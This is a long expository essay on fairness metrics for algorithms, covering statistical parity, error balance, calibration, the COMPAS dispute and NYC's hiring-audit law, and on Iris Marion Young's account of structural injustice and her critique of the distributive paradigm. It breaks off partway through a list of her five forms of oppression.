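# Iris Marion Young's concept of structural injustice, and whether fairness metrics for algorithms can capture it

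## What fairness metrics measure

Fairness metrics are statistics that compare an algorithm's decisions, errors or risk scores across groups of people, such as women and men, or Black and white defendants. Researchers in educational testing developed similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s to find out whether entrance tests were biased, according to the textbook chapter *Classification*. Computer scientists took up the problem again in the 2010s, as courts, lenders and employers came to rely on software that sorts people by their predicted behaviour.

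### From data to decision

Such software compares data about a person, such as income, past arrests or schooling, with records of earlier cases whose outcomes are known. It then produces a score that estimates how likely the outcome is for someone with those characteristics. The organisation using the software picks a threshold, and the decision, such as whether someone gets a loan or goes to jail, depends on which side of the threshold the score falls. In courts and hospitals, the score usually goes to an official who makes the final decision.

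An algorithm's target variable is the recorded outcome it learns to predict, such as a new arrest within two years or a payment more than 90 days late. The right threshold for a decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one breaks even only when the chance of repayment reaches six in seven, about 86%, so it will turn away many people who would probably have repaid.

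Race and sex are sensitive attributes, characteristics that law or custom protects. Deleting them from the data does little to make the result neutral, because many other items in a large data set correlate weakly with race or sex. An algorithm can combine these items to infer group membership quite accurately. This is one reason researchers test a system's outputs for each group instead of only inspecting its inputs.

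What the outputs should look like is a moral question, and people usually look to theories of distributive justice for an answer. A society's laws, institutions and policies leave some people with more benefits and burdens than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, the theories offer moral guidance on which arrangements to prefer. Strict egalitarians want everyone to have the same level of material goods. The American philosopher John Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Other theories are based on welfare, on what people deserve through their work, or on liberty and self-ownership.

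Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues that most fairness metrics are mathematical translations of principles of distributive justice. The good being distributed may be material, such as a job or a loan, or computational, such as the accuracy of a prediction. The translation is loose because, as Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) point out in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, theories of distributive justice mostly concern what individuals should receive, while the common metrics compare groups. Two groups can have identical averages while individuals within each fare very differently.

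### Three metrics

Researchers have proposed dozens of metrics, but most belong to one of three families. In the notation used here, A is a person's group and Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 if the person reoffends and Y = 0 if not. S is the risk score. D is the decision, with D = 1 if the system flags the person as high risk. P(X | Z) is the probability of X among people for whom Z is true.

Statistical parity holds when the groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. With only two possible decisions, this is the same as flagging equal shares of each group:

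P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

Statistical parity suits cases where all groups have an equal claim to the good in question. It ignores how carefully anyone made the decisions. A company could satisfy it by hiring 10% of the applicants from one group after diligent selection and 10% from another at random. The random hires would probably do worse at the job, which would give their group a bad record.

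Error balance holds when the false positive rate and the false negative rate are both equal across groups. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend. The false negative rate is the share of people rated low risk among those who do:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

Metrics that compare error rates across groups are based on the idea that people who later behave in the same way should face the same risk of a mistake, whichever group they belong to. These metrics draw attention to who is harmed by errors. They also treat the recorded outcome as the correct answer, so they are unreliable when the record is wrong.

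Calibration holds when a given score corresponds to the same observed frequency of the outcome in every group. For every score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b)

Calibration requires that if 60% of the white defendants with a score of 7 reoffend, 60% of the Black defendants with that score do too. Without it, a judge who knew these rates would have a reason to read the same score differently depending on a defendant's race. Calibration is the easiest of these properties to obtain, because ordinary training tends to produce it, at least approximately, when group membership can be determined from the data. A rule that required only calibration would therefore change little in practice.

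### A worked example

Suppose an algorithm sorts two groups of 1,000 defendants into "high risk" and "low risk". The base rate, the share of a group that reoffends, is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. In both groups, defendants labeled "high risk" have a 60% chance of reoffending and those labeled "low risk" have a 20% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
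| Reoffend | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Flagged as high risk | 750 | 250 |
| Reoffend among those flagged | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 250 | 750 |
| Reoffend among those rated low risk | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (about 14%) |
| False negative rate | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The base rates and the meaning of the labels determine that 750 people in group A and 250 in group B are labeled high-risk. Since 60% of people labeled high-risk and 20% of those labeled low-risk reoffend, group A must have 750 people in the high-risk category to produce 500 reoffenders, while group B needs only 250 to produce 300.

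The score is calibrated, since people with the same label are equally likely to reoffend in either group. Statistical parity fails badly, because the algorithm flags three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B. Error balance also fails. A member of group A who will never reoffend has a 60% chance of being labeled high risk, about four times the chance for a non-reoffender in group B. The algorithm labels half of the future reoffenders in group B low risk, compared with a tenth of those in group A.

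Equalizing the error rates would make the same label imply a different risk in each group. Suppose a different algorithm had false positive and false negative rates of 30% in both groups. In group A it would flag 350 of the 500 reoffenders and 150 of the 500 others, so 70% of the people flagged would reoffend. In group B it would flag 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 210 of the 700 others, so only half would. Flagging 500 people in each group to achieve statistical parity has a similar effect. Using the original score, the algorithm would have to leave 250 high-risk people in group A unflagged and flag 250 low-risk people in group B. If it picked them at random, 60% of those flagged in group A would reoffend, compared with 40% in group B.

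The arithmetic behind this is general. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets it out in one equation, where p is a group's base rate, FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the example, PPV is 60% in both groups, so the middle factor is two thirds in both. The first factor is 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B. If the false negative rates were equal too, the false positive rate in group B would have to be 3/7 of the rate in group A. This implies Chouldechova's result that, when base rates differ, an imperfect instrument with equal PPV across groups cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Equal PPV, or predictive parity, is closely related to calibration, and a calibrated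 score with only two levels always satisfies it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores with any number of levels. They required calibration within each group, so that, for example, 60% of the people in each group who score 0.6 have the outcome. They also required the two groups to have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and the same average score among people who do not. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect, meaning the data determine whether each person will have the outcome, or if the groups have equal base rates. A score can approximately meet the conditions only if one of these situations approximately holds. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to software.

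Statistical parity is also hard to combine with the other metrics. If scores have the same distribution in both groups, and a given score means the same chance of reoffending in each, then the groups must have equal base rates. When base rates differ, statistical parity conflicts with error balance too, provided that the outcome is binary and the score carries some information about it.

A decision-maker can partly reconcile calibration with equal error rates by using a finely graded, calibrated score and setting a separate threshold for each group. Two people with the same score may then get different decisions because of their group, which many people regard as discrimination in its own right. *Classification* illustrates the effects of threshold choice with credit scores that the US Federal Reserve published for about 174,000 people. When a lender sets thresholds so that every racial group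 has the same acceptance rate, the false positive rate (here, the share of loans approved among people who go on to fall seriously behind) is more than three times as high for Black borrowers as for Asian borrowers.

Mathematicians have not found a way around the conflict between calibration and error balance. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett accept that the two are incompatible outside trivial cases and study how far each can hold approximately.

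### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. A company then called Northpointe made it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of its use in Broward County, Florida, where officials consulted the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS did not use race as an input. Reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them with later arrest records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives the results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, with percentages rounded.

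| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| Reoffended among those so rated | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica took the error rates as evidence of bias. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be scored as a risk. Northpointe answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity, and outside researchers showed that it was well calibrated by race. Both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica replied that the company was judging the tool from the position of its customers, mainly judges, and that the tool looked very different to a defendant it had wrongly classified as a future criminal.

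Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected. With base rates of 51% and 39%, predictive parity guarantees that the groups will differ in at least one error rate, and the imbalance in COMPAS remained when she raised the threshold. She still thought the imbalance could cause harm. Suppose a court gives every high-risk defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, which is ten months shorter. On ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two months more on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

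*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the reporters had made an error in assembling the two-year sample, which inflated the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% in a corrected sample. The base rates in the table are therefore too high, and the shares of flagged people who reoffended are also inaccurate. The central point still holds because the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its charge.

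Philosophers have since argued over which metric, if any, expresses fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that the principle of treating like cases alike does not settle the matter. The principle favours calibration if defendants are alike when they have the same score, but error balance if they are alike when they will behave in the same way. Brian Hedden holds that calibration is the only statistical criterion that fairness requires. Deborah Hellman treats a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of possible unfairness. The use of the score also matters, because a false positive that sends someone to jail harms them, while one that brings an offer of drug treatment may benefit them. Ben Green and Lily Hu reject the framing altogether and argue that a conflict between statistics does not show that fairness itself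 is impossible.

### Where the metrics are in use

The most concrete requirement in American employment law is a form of statistical parity. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each category of race, ethnicity and sex by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected category. If the "low risk" label in the worked example were an invitation to a job interview, group A would have an impact ratio of 25% divided by 75%, or one third. American discussions of indirect discrimination commonly use 80% as a benchmark.

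The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the city's AI hiring law as the first of its kind in the country and notes that few of the bills introduced since have passed. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing the handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the city agency under its new commissioner.

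Other states rely more on general prohibitions. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in such decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). California regulators are also scrutinizing hiring tools more closely, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

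Even by the metrics' own standards, a passed audit may not show that a tool is fair. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. An average over many jobs can look balanced even when the figures for particular jobs are not.

Tests of language models often follow the same logic. A tester changes only the name or the stated group in a prompt and compares how often the model gives each answer. Such comparisons measure discrepancies at the level of the model, which are the most commonly studied form of algorithmic bias, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The term also covers problems in how people frame a task, collect data and deploy a system.

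With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, eight counts are enough to compute every metric in all three families, one for each combination of group, outcome and decision. These counts don't show how the groups came to differ. For example, the same gap in acceptance rates could come from a spiteful manager or from generations of unequal schooling.

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) was concerned with cases of the latter kind. She used the term structural injustice for social processes that put large groups under threat of domination or deprivation while widening the options of others, mostly without anyone breaking a rule. She also argued that political philosophers were wrong to treat justice as a matter of who gets how much of what. If she was right, a statistic about how loans or errors are distributed may leave out the most important injustice. Kasirzadeh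 draws that conclusion about algorithmic fairness in its current scope. Other researchers think that gaps between groups are one sign of structural injustice, and some propose new measures aimed at the social conditions behind the gaps.

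## How structural injustice arises in Young's account

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a public lecture at the University of Kansas, Young (2003) introduced structural injustice through the story of a fictional tenant named Sandy. She retold the story in her last book, and many later writers on the subject start from it.

### Sandy's search for an apartment

Sandy is a white single mother who rents an apartment in the centre of an American city. A developer buys the building to turn it into condominiums. The seller is entitled to sell, and the developer expects to earn more from selling the apartments than from renting them out. Sandy doesn't much mind leaving, since the place is falling apart and she thinks the rent is too high. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall, two bus rides away, and spends more than three hours a day commuting, so she decides to look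 for somewhere closer to her job but still on a bus line.

The advertised rents shock Sandy. An agent at an apartment-finding service searches hard and goes out of his way to arrange meetings, but he can offer only what is on the market. Most of the homes near the mall are single-family houses, because builders put up what local land use rules allow and buyers want. Apartments nearby are scarce, so their owners charge high rents. The suburban apartments in Sandy's price range are on the far side of the city, and few of the cheaper ones in the city seem decent and safe for her two children. The bus journey to work would be long from any of these places.

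So Sandy buys a car. She spends her savings on the down payment, a normal requirement when buying on credit, and sets aside part of her rent money for the instalments. She also applies for a housing subsidy, but officials tell her the wait is about two years.

After two months of searching, with the eviction date close, Sandy settles for a one-bedroom apartment at least 45 minutes' drive from work. She plans to let the children share the bedroom while she uses a fold-out bed in the living room. Then the landlord asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as many landlords do to protect themselves against unpaid rent and damage. Sandy no longer has the money, and she now faces homelessness.

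Nobody in the story cheats Sandy or wishes her harm. Young lists the people whose normal actions add up to the housing shortage, including renters, home buyers, mortgage lenders, brokers, developers, land use regulators and transport planners. Most of them could defend their actions by citing a rule or practice that almost everyone accepts. A landlord who waived the deposit would help Sandy but would take on a risk that competing landlords avoid, and the next tenant without savings would still be asked for a deposit elsewhere.

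In Young's example, Sandy is white. If an auditor compared rejected rental applications by race, hers would fall in a group that landlords tend to treat better. The audit could find no racial gap even while tenants of every race with her income and savings kept losing their homes. Sandy and those tenants share a social position, which is a place in a social structure relative to other people, such as landlords and lenders.

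### What Young means by structure

Rawls argued that justice is about the basic structure of society, meaning the way major institutions assign rights, duties and advantages. Young agreed but thought he said little about what a structure is. In her account, a social structure consists of the rules, routines, resources, physical surroundings and accumulated results of past action that open options to some people and close them to others. She built this account from the work of the sociologists Peter Blau and Anthony Giddens and the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre.

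Blau described a social structure as a space of positions that people occupy, each of which exists only in relation to others. Nobody can be a landlord without tenants, or a lender without borrowers. Sandy experiences the housing market mostly as limits on what she can do. The owner of an apartment complex and the head of a zoning board have far more freedom to act, though they also face limits. An owner with a mortgage, for example, has to collect enough rent to repay the bank.

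The limits reinforce one another. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young borrows the philosopher Marilyn Frye's comparison of oppression to a birdcage. Anyone who looks at one wire at a time will wonder why the bird does not fly around it. Sandy might have coped with high rents near the mall, slow buses or a large deposit if she had faced only one of them. But the rents push her to live far from work, the slow buses push her to buy a car, and the car uses up the money she needs for the deposit.

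Young uses Giddens's explanation of how structures last. People act on rules they have learned, using the resources that their positions give them, and by doing so they keep the rules and positions going. Sandy, for example, wants to live in the suburbs partly because her job is there and partly because most people regard suburbs as more comfortable than city centres. When many people act on that belief, better schools and shops appear in the suburbs, while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money and become less safe. Acting on the belief therefore helps make it true. It also helps raise suburban rents beyond what Sandy can afford, so she contributes in a small way to her own exclusion.

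The political theorist Maeve McKeown objects to this part of the theory in *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), a collection she edited with Jude Browne. She argues that if people reproduce the structure whenever they act, it becomes hard to analyse who has power over it and how it could change. She prefers to treat structures and people as separate things that affect each other. The housing case gives her objection some support, because Sandy and the zoning board both act within the rules, but only the board can rewrite any of them.

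Young took from Sartre the idea that people act among the material results of past decisions, which he called the practico-inert. Planners decided long ago where to put highways and rail lines, and those decisions still affect which jobs people can reach from their homes. Even a well-intentioned planner today has to start with the existing roads and rail lines.

Sartre also wrote about counter-finalities, collective results that go against what the participants wanted. For example, drivers who all set out to save time can cause a traffic jam that makes one another late. Young says that presumably nobody intends for large numbers of tenants to cut back on food and dental care to pay the rent, or to sleep in a community centre. Such results then become part of the circumstances in which people make their next decisions.

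Wrongdoing can still be part of the process. Young's account of racial segregation in American cities includes plain discrimination, which confines many people of colour to neighbourhoods that white residents leave if they can. Owners there let buildings decay because property values seem to be falling, and investors stay away. Politicians give more attention to richer and whiter districts, so schools, fire protection and rubbish collection get worse. Employers close nearby plants and open new ones in distant suburbs, for reasons that may have nothing to do with race. Children in these neighbourhoods get a poor education and have few job prospects. Even if the authorities caught and punished everyone who still discriminated, the decayed buildings, weak schools and distant jobs would remain.

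Such arrangements last partly because people with influence don't need to defend them. Jonathan Wolff, a philosopher who contributed to Browne and McKeown's volume, compares the process to natural selection. Powerful people get a practice changed when its side effects hurt them, but may not notice or care when the side effects hurt only others. Over time, the surviving practices tend to be those that protect privilege, although nobody chose them for that purpose.

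### The definition and its parts

Young's later definition comes from *Responsibility for Justice*, her unfinished book, published in 2011. There she calls an injustice structural if social processes expose large groups of people to a "systematic threat of domination or deprivation", where deprivation means lacking what they need to develop and use their capacities. The same processes allow others to dominate, or give them a wide range of opportunities to develop and use their own capacities.

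Young's definition refers to social processes, so it covers only harms that arise from what people and institutions do. It also refers to large groups, so it excludes misfortunes that affect only one household. Young thought that Sandy's story, with minor variations, applied to hundreds of thousands of people in the United States.

A systematic threat of harm is enough for structural injustice, even if the harm never occurs. If a relative lent Sandy the deposit, she would have a home, but another building sale or a broken-down car could soon put her back where she was. Young counted such tenants' vulnerability to homelessness as an injustice in itself. Wolff welcomes this feature of the definition.

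Domination, in Young's sense, means being shut out of deciding one's own actions or their conditions. Sandy has no say in the sale of her building or in the land use rules near the mall. She also suffers deprivation, since as a parent who spends three hours a day on buses, she has little time to train for a better job. *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?* (2020), a draft paper by the American philosopher David Estlund, interprets Young's definition as requiring inequality combined with either domination or deprivation.

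The inequality comes from the clause about other people's opportunities. The process that displaces Sandy gives better-off buyers renovated homes near the city centre and her old landlord a sale. Wolff doubts that a strict definition should include this clause. He argues that domination normally requires someone who dominates, but people can be deprived without anyone gaining from it. If someone did gain, that person would seem to have an obvious duty to compensate the victims, and it would be much clearer who should act. He prefers to read Young's formula as a sufficient condition, so that other cases could also count as structural injustice.

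Young contrasts structural injustice with wrongs committed by an identifiable agent. A landlord who keeps a deposit and disappears has wronged one tenant, and a court can establish what he did. In structural cases, it is often impossible to trace which action caused which part of the result. Someone who buys a renovated condominium may know that such purchases push out poorer tenants, but nobody can say that this particular purchase caused Sandy's landlord to sell. In Browne and McKeown's volume, Browne suggests that untraceability could even be a defining feature of structural injustice.

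Young also distinguishes structural injustice from repressive state policy, such as a law that forbids members of one group to live in certain districts. She thinks that no specific unjust policy explains Sandy's situation. This is the weakest of her distinctions, because government inaction seems to be among the causes. In her own lecture, she describes a shortage of decent, affordable housing as predictable in a city without large-scale non-profit investment, and notes that many European governments do more to correct the market.

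In Browne and McKeown's volume, the legal scholar Virginia Mantouvalou tells the true story of Marcell, who tried to work hard, leave welfare and get a university education, but state bureaucracy kept him in poverty. Mantouvalou argues that specific legal rules that appear legitimate make workers like him easy to exploit, and that the state is responsible for those rules. McKeown distinguishes harms that powerful agents could remedy, or that they deliberately maintain, from harms that nobody can remedy.

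Young also distinguished structural injustice from bad luck, which she compared to a lightning strike in the lecture and to a hurricane in the book. Sandy could have had better luck, but anyone who understood the city's housing market could have predicted that many people would end up in her position. Luck egalitarians, who hold that society should compensate people for disadvantages that are not their fault, could support Sandy's claim without asking whether a market or a storm had caused her trouble. Young thought the social cause made an important difference, but she admitted in a footnote that she did not have space to defend the distinction.

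### Gaps between groups as evidence

Young used inequalities between groups to find the social processes that produce structural injustice. In "Equality of Whom?", a 2001 article in the *Journal of Political Philosophy*, she defended comparing groups, such as women and men, against philosophers who wanted to compare only individuals. She agreed with them that inequality matters because of what it does to individuals, but argued that comparing groups can reveal its causes. Two people may have different incomes because of taste, illness, effort or chance. Those explanations become less convincing when people in one social position do worse than people in another across income, housing, schooling and health.

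Young defined structural inequality as the constraints people face, as the cumulative effect of their social positions, relative to people whose positions give them more options or easier access to benefits. An observed gap is evidence of this kind of inequality, but to establish it, Young also required an explanation of how rules, many people's decisions and the unintended effects of those decisions combine to produce the gap and keep restricting one group more than another.

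Young draws on the philosopher Susan Okin's work on the family to give an example of such an explanation. Suppose women earn less than men. Employers design good jobs for people who can work at least forty hours a week all year round, while families and schools expect women to look after the children. When a couple needs someone at home, it often makes financial sense for the woman to cut her hours, because her partner earns more. Her career then suffers, and she comes to depend on his income. This can give him more power within the marriage and leave her and the children poor if the marriage ends. Employers see many women with interrupted careers and keep assuming that women do the domestic work.

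In *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, the philosopher Chris Lyon (2022) imagines a society where people with surnames from A to M earn more, on the whole, than people with surnames from N to Z, purely by coincidence. By Young's standard this is not a structural inequality, however large the gap. If schools had instead filled their places in alphabetical order for decades and run out before they reached N, the income figures could be exactly the same, but they would be evidence of a process that restricts the opportunities of half the population.

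Lyon also offers a reason to think in terms of groups even if only individuals ultimately matter. Relations between groups shape the lives of people not yet born, whom nobody can name in advance. When women in some countries changed the roles available to them at home and at work in the twentieth century, they altered the choices open to later generations of women and men. A survey of how each living person was doing at the time would have missed this effect.

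Critics of the idea of institutional racism have asked for a similar explanation. Matthew, a philosopher at York University in Canada, argues that people who call an institution racist because of its unequal effects have no plausible account of what makes it racist. Young's requirement partly answers this kind of objection, because she does not base the charge of injustice on the effects alone.

Structural injustice can also exist where results are equal, because some people in a constrained position are unusually clever, hard-working or lucky, and some with every advantage waste it. Young denied that two people with similar incomes are equals if one of them had to overcome far more obstacles. Young (2011), in *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, also discusses the legal scholar Owen Fiss's argument that treating people alike when their social advantages are very different can leave inequality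 in place or make it worse. For example, the landlord's deposit rule is the same for every applicant, but it keeps out those without savings.

### If nobody acts wrongly

If everyone behaved acceptably, it is not obvious why Sandy's situation is unjust and not merely unfortunate. Estlund calls this the culprit problem. In her lecture, Young says the situation is unjust because Sandy's difficulties have a social cause, and she assumes for the rest of the argument that it is an injustice. Estlund agrees with another critic, Jeffrey Reiman, that Young never really argues for this.

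Whether Sandy has been wronged or has only been unfortunate affects which feelings make sense. People who have been wronged have grounds for resentment and indignation. Getting angry at a stone after stubbing a toe on it is a kind of mistake. If Sandy has only been unfortunate, other people may still have a duty to help her, but she has no grievance against her society.

Young considers a few people who might be to blame, including the landlord and the broker, and argues persuasively that none of them needs to have done anything wrong. Estlund thinks she stops looking for culprits too early. She says little about lawmakers, lobbyists, voters or people who neglect to vote. People can also be at fault for carelessness or for failing to act, without any ill will.

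The fault may also lie in the past. If a builder ignores the safety code and the building collapses decades later, the builder has wronged the people inside, even if he died long before. Estlund thinks that much present-day racial inequality results from past wrongs in this way, and that Sandy's predicament may too.

This probably covers more cases than Young allowed, but perhaps not all. Long-standing patterns take time to change, and people may not know which reforms would work. Reform may also take more effort than morality demands of anyone. Estlund accepts that bad conditions could therefore persist for a while among people who are all doing their duty, and that it would be hard to stop calling those conditions unjust.

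His main argument is that a social structure cannot be a wrong in itself. Imagine that a hurricane destroys the police force of a town called Plainville, and the town cannot replace it for several years. Stronger residents can now rob weaker ones without fear of punishment. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory, that power to interfere is already a form of domination, even if nobody uses it. Yet the storm produced it, and nobody can reasonably resent a storm. If the same pattern of domination can arise without giving anyone a grievance, the pattern alone cannot make a situation a wrong.

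Young can accept this conclusion, because her definition refers to social processes and she contrasts Sandy with someone whose house blew away. It is harder to explain why a social cause should matter if nobody was at fault. Estlund argues that people's failure to change the rules cannot explain this, because the situation was unjust before anyone had a chance to fix it, though the failure might be a further wrong.

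A better answer is that, unlike hurricanes, the rules of property, lending and land use are made and enforced by people. If Sandy refuses to leave her apartment, officials can remove her, and she can ask them to justify the rules they are enforcing. Estlund considers a related proposal, based on the German philosopher Rainer Forst's view that social arrangements must be justifiable to everyone who lives under them. He suspects that it brings individual conduct back in, since we usually ask for justifications of what people do. He may be right, but this is less damaging to Young than it sounds, because even when an official enforces an unjust rule in good faith, the tenant who loses her home still has a complaint about the rule.

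Wolff takes a more piecemeal approach. He accepts that some harms with structural causes are not injustices. For example, when millions of shoppers start buying online, many shops lose business, but owners who still make a decent profit may have no claim of justice. A harm becomes an injustice only if there is some further reason to regard it as one, such as that it falls on people who were already disadvantaged, or that it upsets plans people had good reason to rely on, as when a family moves somewhere for its bus service and the city then cuts the route.

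Sandy's case involves harm to someone who already has little, and many egalitarian theories would call it unjust for that reason. Someone who thinks that any result of fair transactions is fair would disagree, and the story alone gives that person no reason to change their mind. Rawls also held that a society can become unjust while individuals act fairly, because the combined result of many separate transactions gradually erodes the background conditions that made them fair. Estlund puts his question to Rawls as well and does not claim to have refuted either Young or Rawls.

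He leaves open whether structural injustice can exist without culprits. If his argument about the hurricane is right, two cities could have the same rents, the same number of evictions and the same kinds of people at risk, and only one of them might be unjust. For example, a storm may have destroyed the cheap apartments in one city last year, while the zoning board in the other has refused for forty years to let anyone build them.

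## Young's case against reducing justice to distribution

Anyone who compared those two cities only by who has what would have to call them equally just. Young argued in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that most political philosophers judged justice this way, and she called their approach the distributive paradigm.

### Justice as the division of goods

Philosophers with very different politics treat justice as a matter of distribution. Rawls wanted a standard for assessing the "distributive aspects" of society's basic structure. Bruce Ackerman, another liberal, began by asking who is entitled to how much manna, an imaginary resource that can turn into any good people want. Socialist philosophers mostly argued for a different principle of division. Michael Walzer came closer to what Young wanted, because he criticised how one good, such as money, automatically gives people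 access to others. But he still relied on the language of distribution, even discussing the just distribution of love and affection in families.

In Young's view, these philosophers picture society as separate people holding larger or smaller bundles of goods, where the only relation that matters between two people is whose bundle is larger. This picture reduces a landlord and a tenant to a richer person and a poorer one, and omits the landlord's ability to evict the tenant. It also covers only a single moment, so it doesn't show how the bundles became unequal.

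Young uses Americans' public complaints to argue that a purely distributive account of justice leaves something out. Residents of a rural Massachusetts town organised against a huge hazardous waste plant, objecting in leaflets that state law gave the town no right to refuse it. In an Ohio city, a major employer announced without warning or consultation that it would close its plant, putting half the city out of work. Black critics protested that television mostly showed Black people as criminals, servants or schemers, and Arab Americans objected to seeing Arabs only as terrorists or gaudy princes. Organisations of clerical workers argued that nobody should have to spend the whole working day typing meaningless numbers at high speed while being monitored.

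Money would not have settled these complaints. People in the Ohio city snickered at talk of compensation because they denied that a private company had the right to wreck the local economy. Young says that the clerical workers would have objected even if they had earned $30,000 a year, about the income of a typical American household in 1990. The waste plant is a less clear case, since a town with a dangerous plant also bears more than its share of risk. But a town that had agreed to take the plant in return for lower taxes would bear the same risk without having the same complaint.

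Young argued that philosophers who concentrate on incomes and jobs take for granted the institutions that produce them. They debate how much tax the rich should pay but accept the rules about what an owner may do with a factory. Marxists had long made this criticism about class, but Young thought it was too narrow because philosophers also take the family for granted. They treat households as the units that receive goods, so they do not ask whether work is divided fairly within them.

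She also thought the Marxist criticism was too vague about what people should evaluate besides goods. Part of her answer was legal rules, such as those that define what owners may do with land or shares. A state cannot distribute these rules the way it can distribute the property itself.

Distribution still mattered to Young. Millions of people were starving while others could have anything they wanted, and she held that any programme for a more just world should begin by getting basic goods to people in severe need. *Radical Justice* (2007), Forst's article on her critique, describes two broad lines of thought about justice, one concerned with distribution and the other with politics. Young's label "distributive" often leads readers to place her on the political side and to think that she was not concerned with social justice. Forst calls this a misunderstanding in *Two Pictures of Justice*.

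### Rights, opportunities and power

Many philosophers count more than money among the goods that justice distributes. Rawls, for example, included rights, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect. Young objected that treating these as goods to distribute turns relations between people into static things.

Young wrote, "Rights are relationships, not things." The chapter *Rights as property* opens with this passage, then examines the rival intuition that having a right is like having control over one's property and oneself. On Young's view, a landlord's right to evict is a rule about what the landlord, the tenant and the police may do to one another. Nobody can store such a right, and a legislature cannot give landlords more of it without changing what tenants may do.

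Similarly, an opportunity is a condition that enables someone to act. It depends on rules, on how other people behave and on what a person has learned to expect of herself. If a school spends the same amount on every pupil but its teachers encourage the boys to study physics and the girls to choose something easier, the girls do not have the same opportunity to become engineers.

Young gives the example of a judge, who has power over a prisoner only because guards, wardens, clerks and parole officers do their jobs. She took from the French philosopher Michel Foucault the idea that much modern power works through ordinary administration, medicine and education, without a ruler who commands subjects. In a large bureaucracy, many people have a little power over others, and hardly any of them can change the policy they carry out. People can therefore be dominated even when power is widely spread.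 That could not happen if power were a stock like money, because domination would then mean that a few people had most of it.

Allen (2008) argues that this account is incomplete because Young tends to equate power with oppression and domination, and so lacks a satisfactory analysis of how people become more powerful, alone or together. In the Ohio case, for example, Young suggests that justice might require giving the workers the option of taking over and running the plant. That would increase their power, but Young's theory explains much more about the company's power to close the plant than about the workers' power to run it.

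### Domination and the five forms of oppression

Young wanted theories of justice to start from domination and oppression. Sandy suffers domination because she has no say in the sale of her building. People suffer oppression when institutions limit their ability to develop and use their capacities and to express their experience. A well-paid engineer who keeps learning on the job but has no say in what the company does suffers domination without much oppression.

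Young's use of "domination" is close to that of other theorists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports broad agreement that domination is a kind of unconstrained, unjust power that lets agents or systems define other agents or control the conditions of their actions. Because this definition includes systems, it allows for domination without a tyrant.

"Oppression" is a more surprising word for such cases, since people traditionally used it for tyranny or conquest, as in South Africa under apartheid. Young, in *Five Faces of Oppression*, an essay that a 2014 collection reprinted, follows the American social movements of the 1960s and 1970s, which also used it for the effects of everyday practices in a well-intentioned liberal society. She thought that activists had wasted effort arguing over whose oppression was the most fundamental. Instead of a single definition,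 she offered five forms, any one of which is enough to make a group oppressed:

- Exploitation is a steady transfer of the results of one group's labour to the benefit of another.
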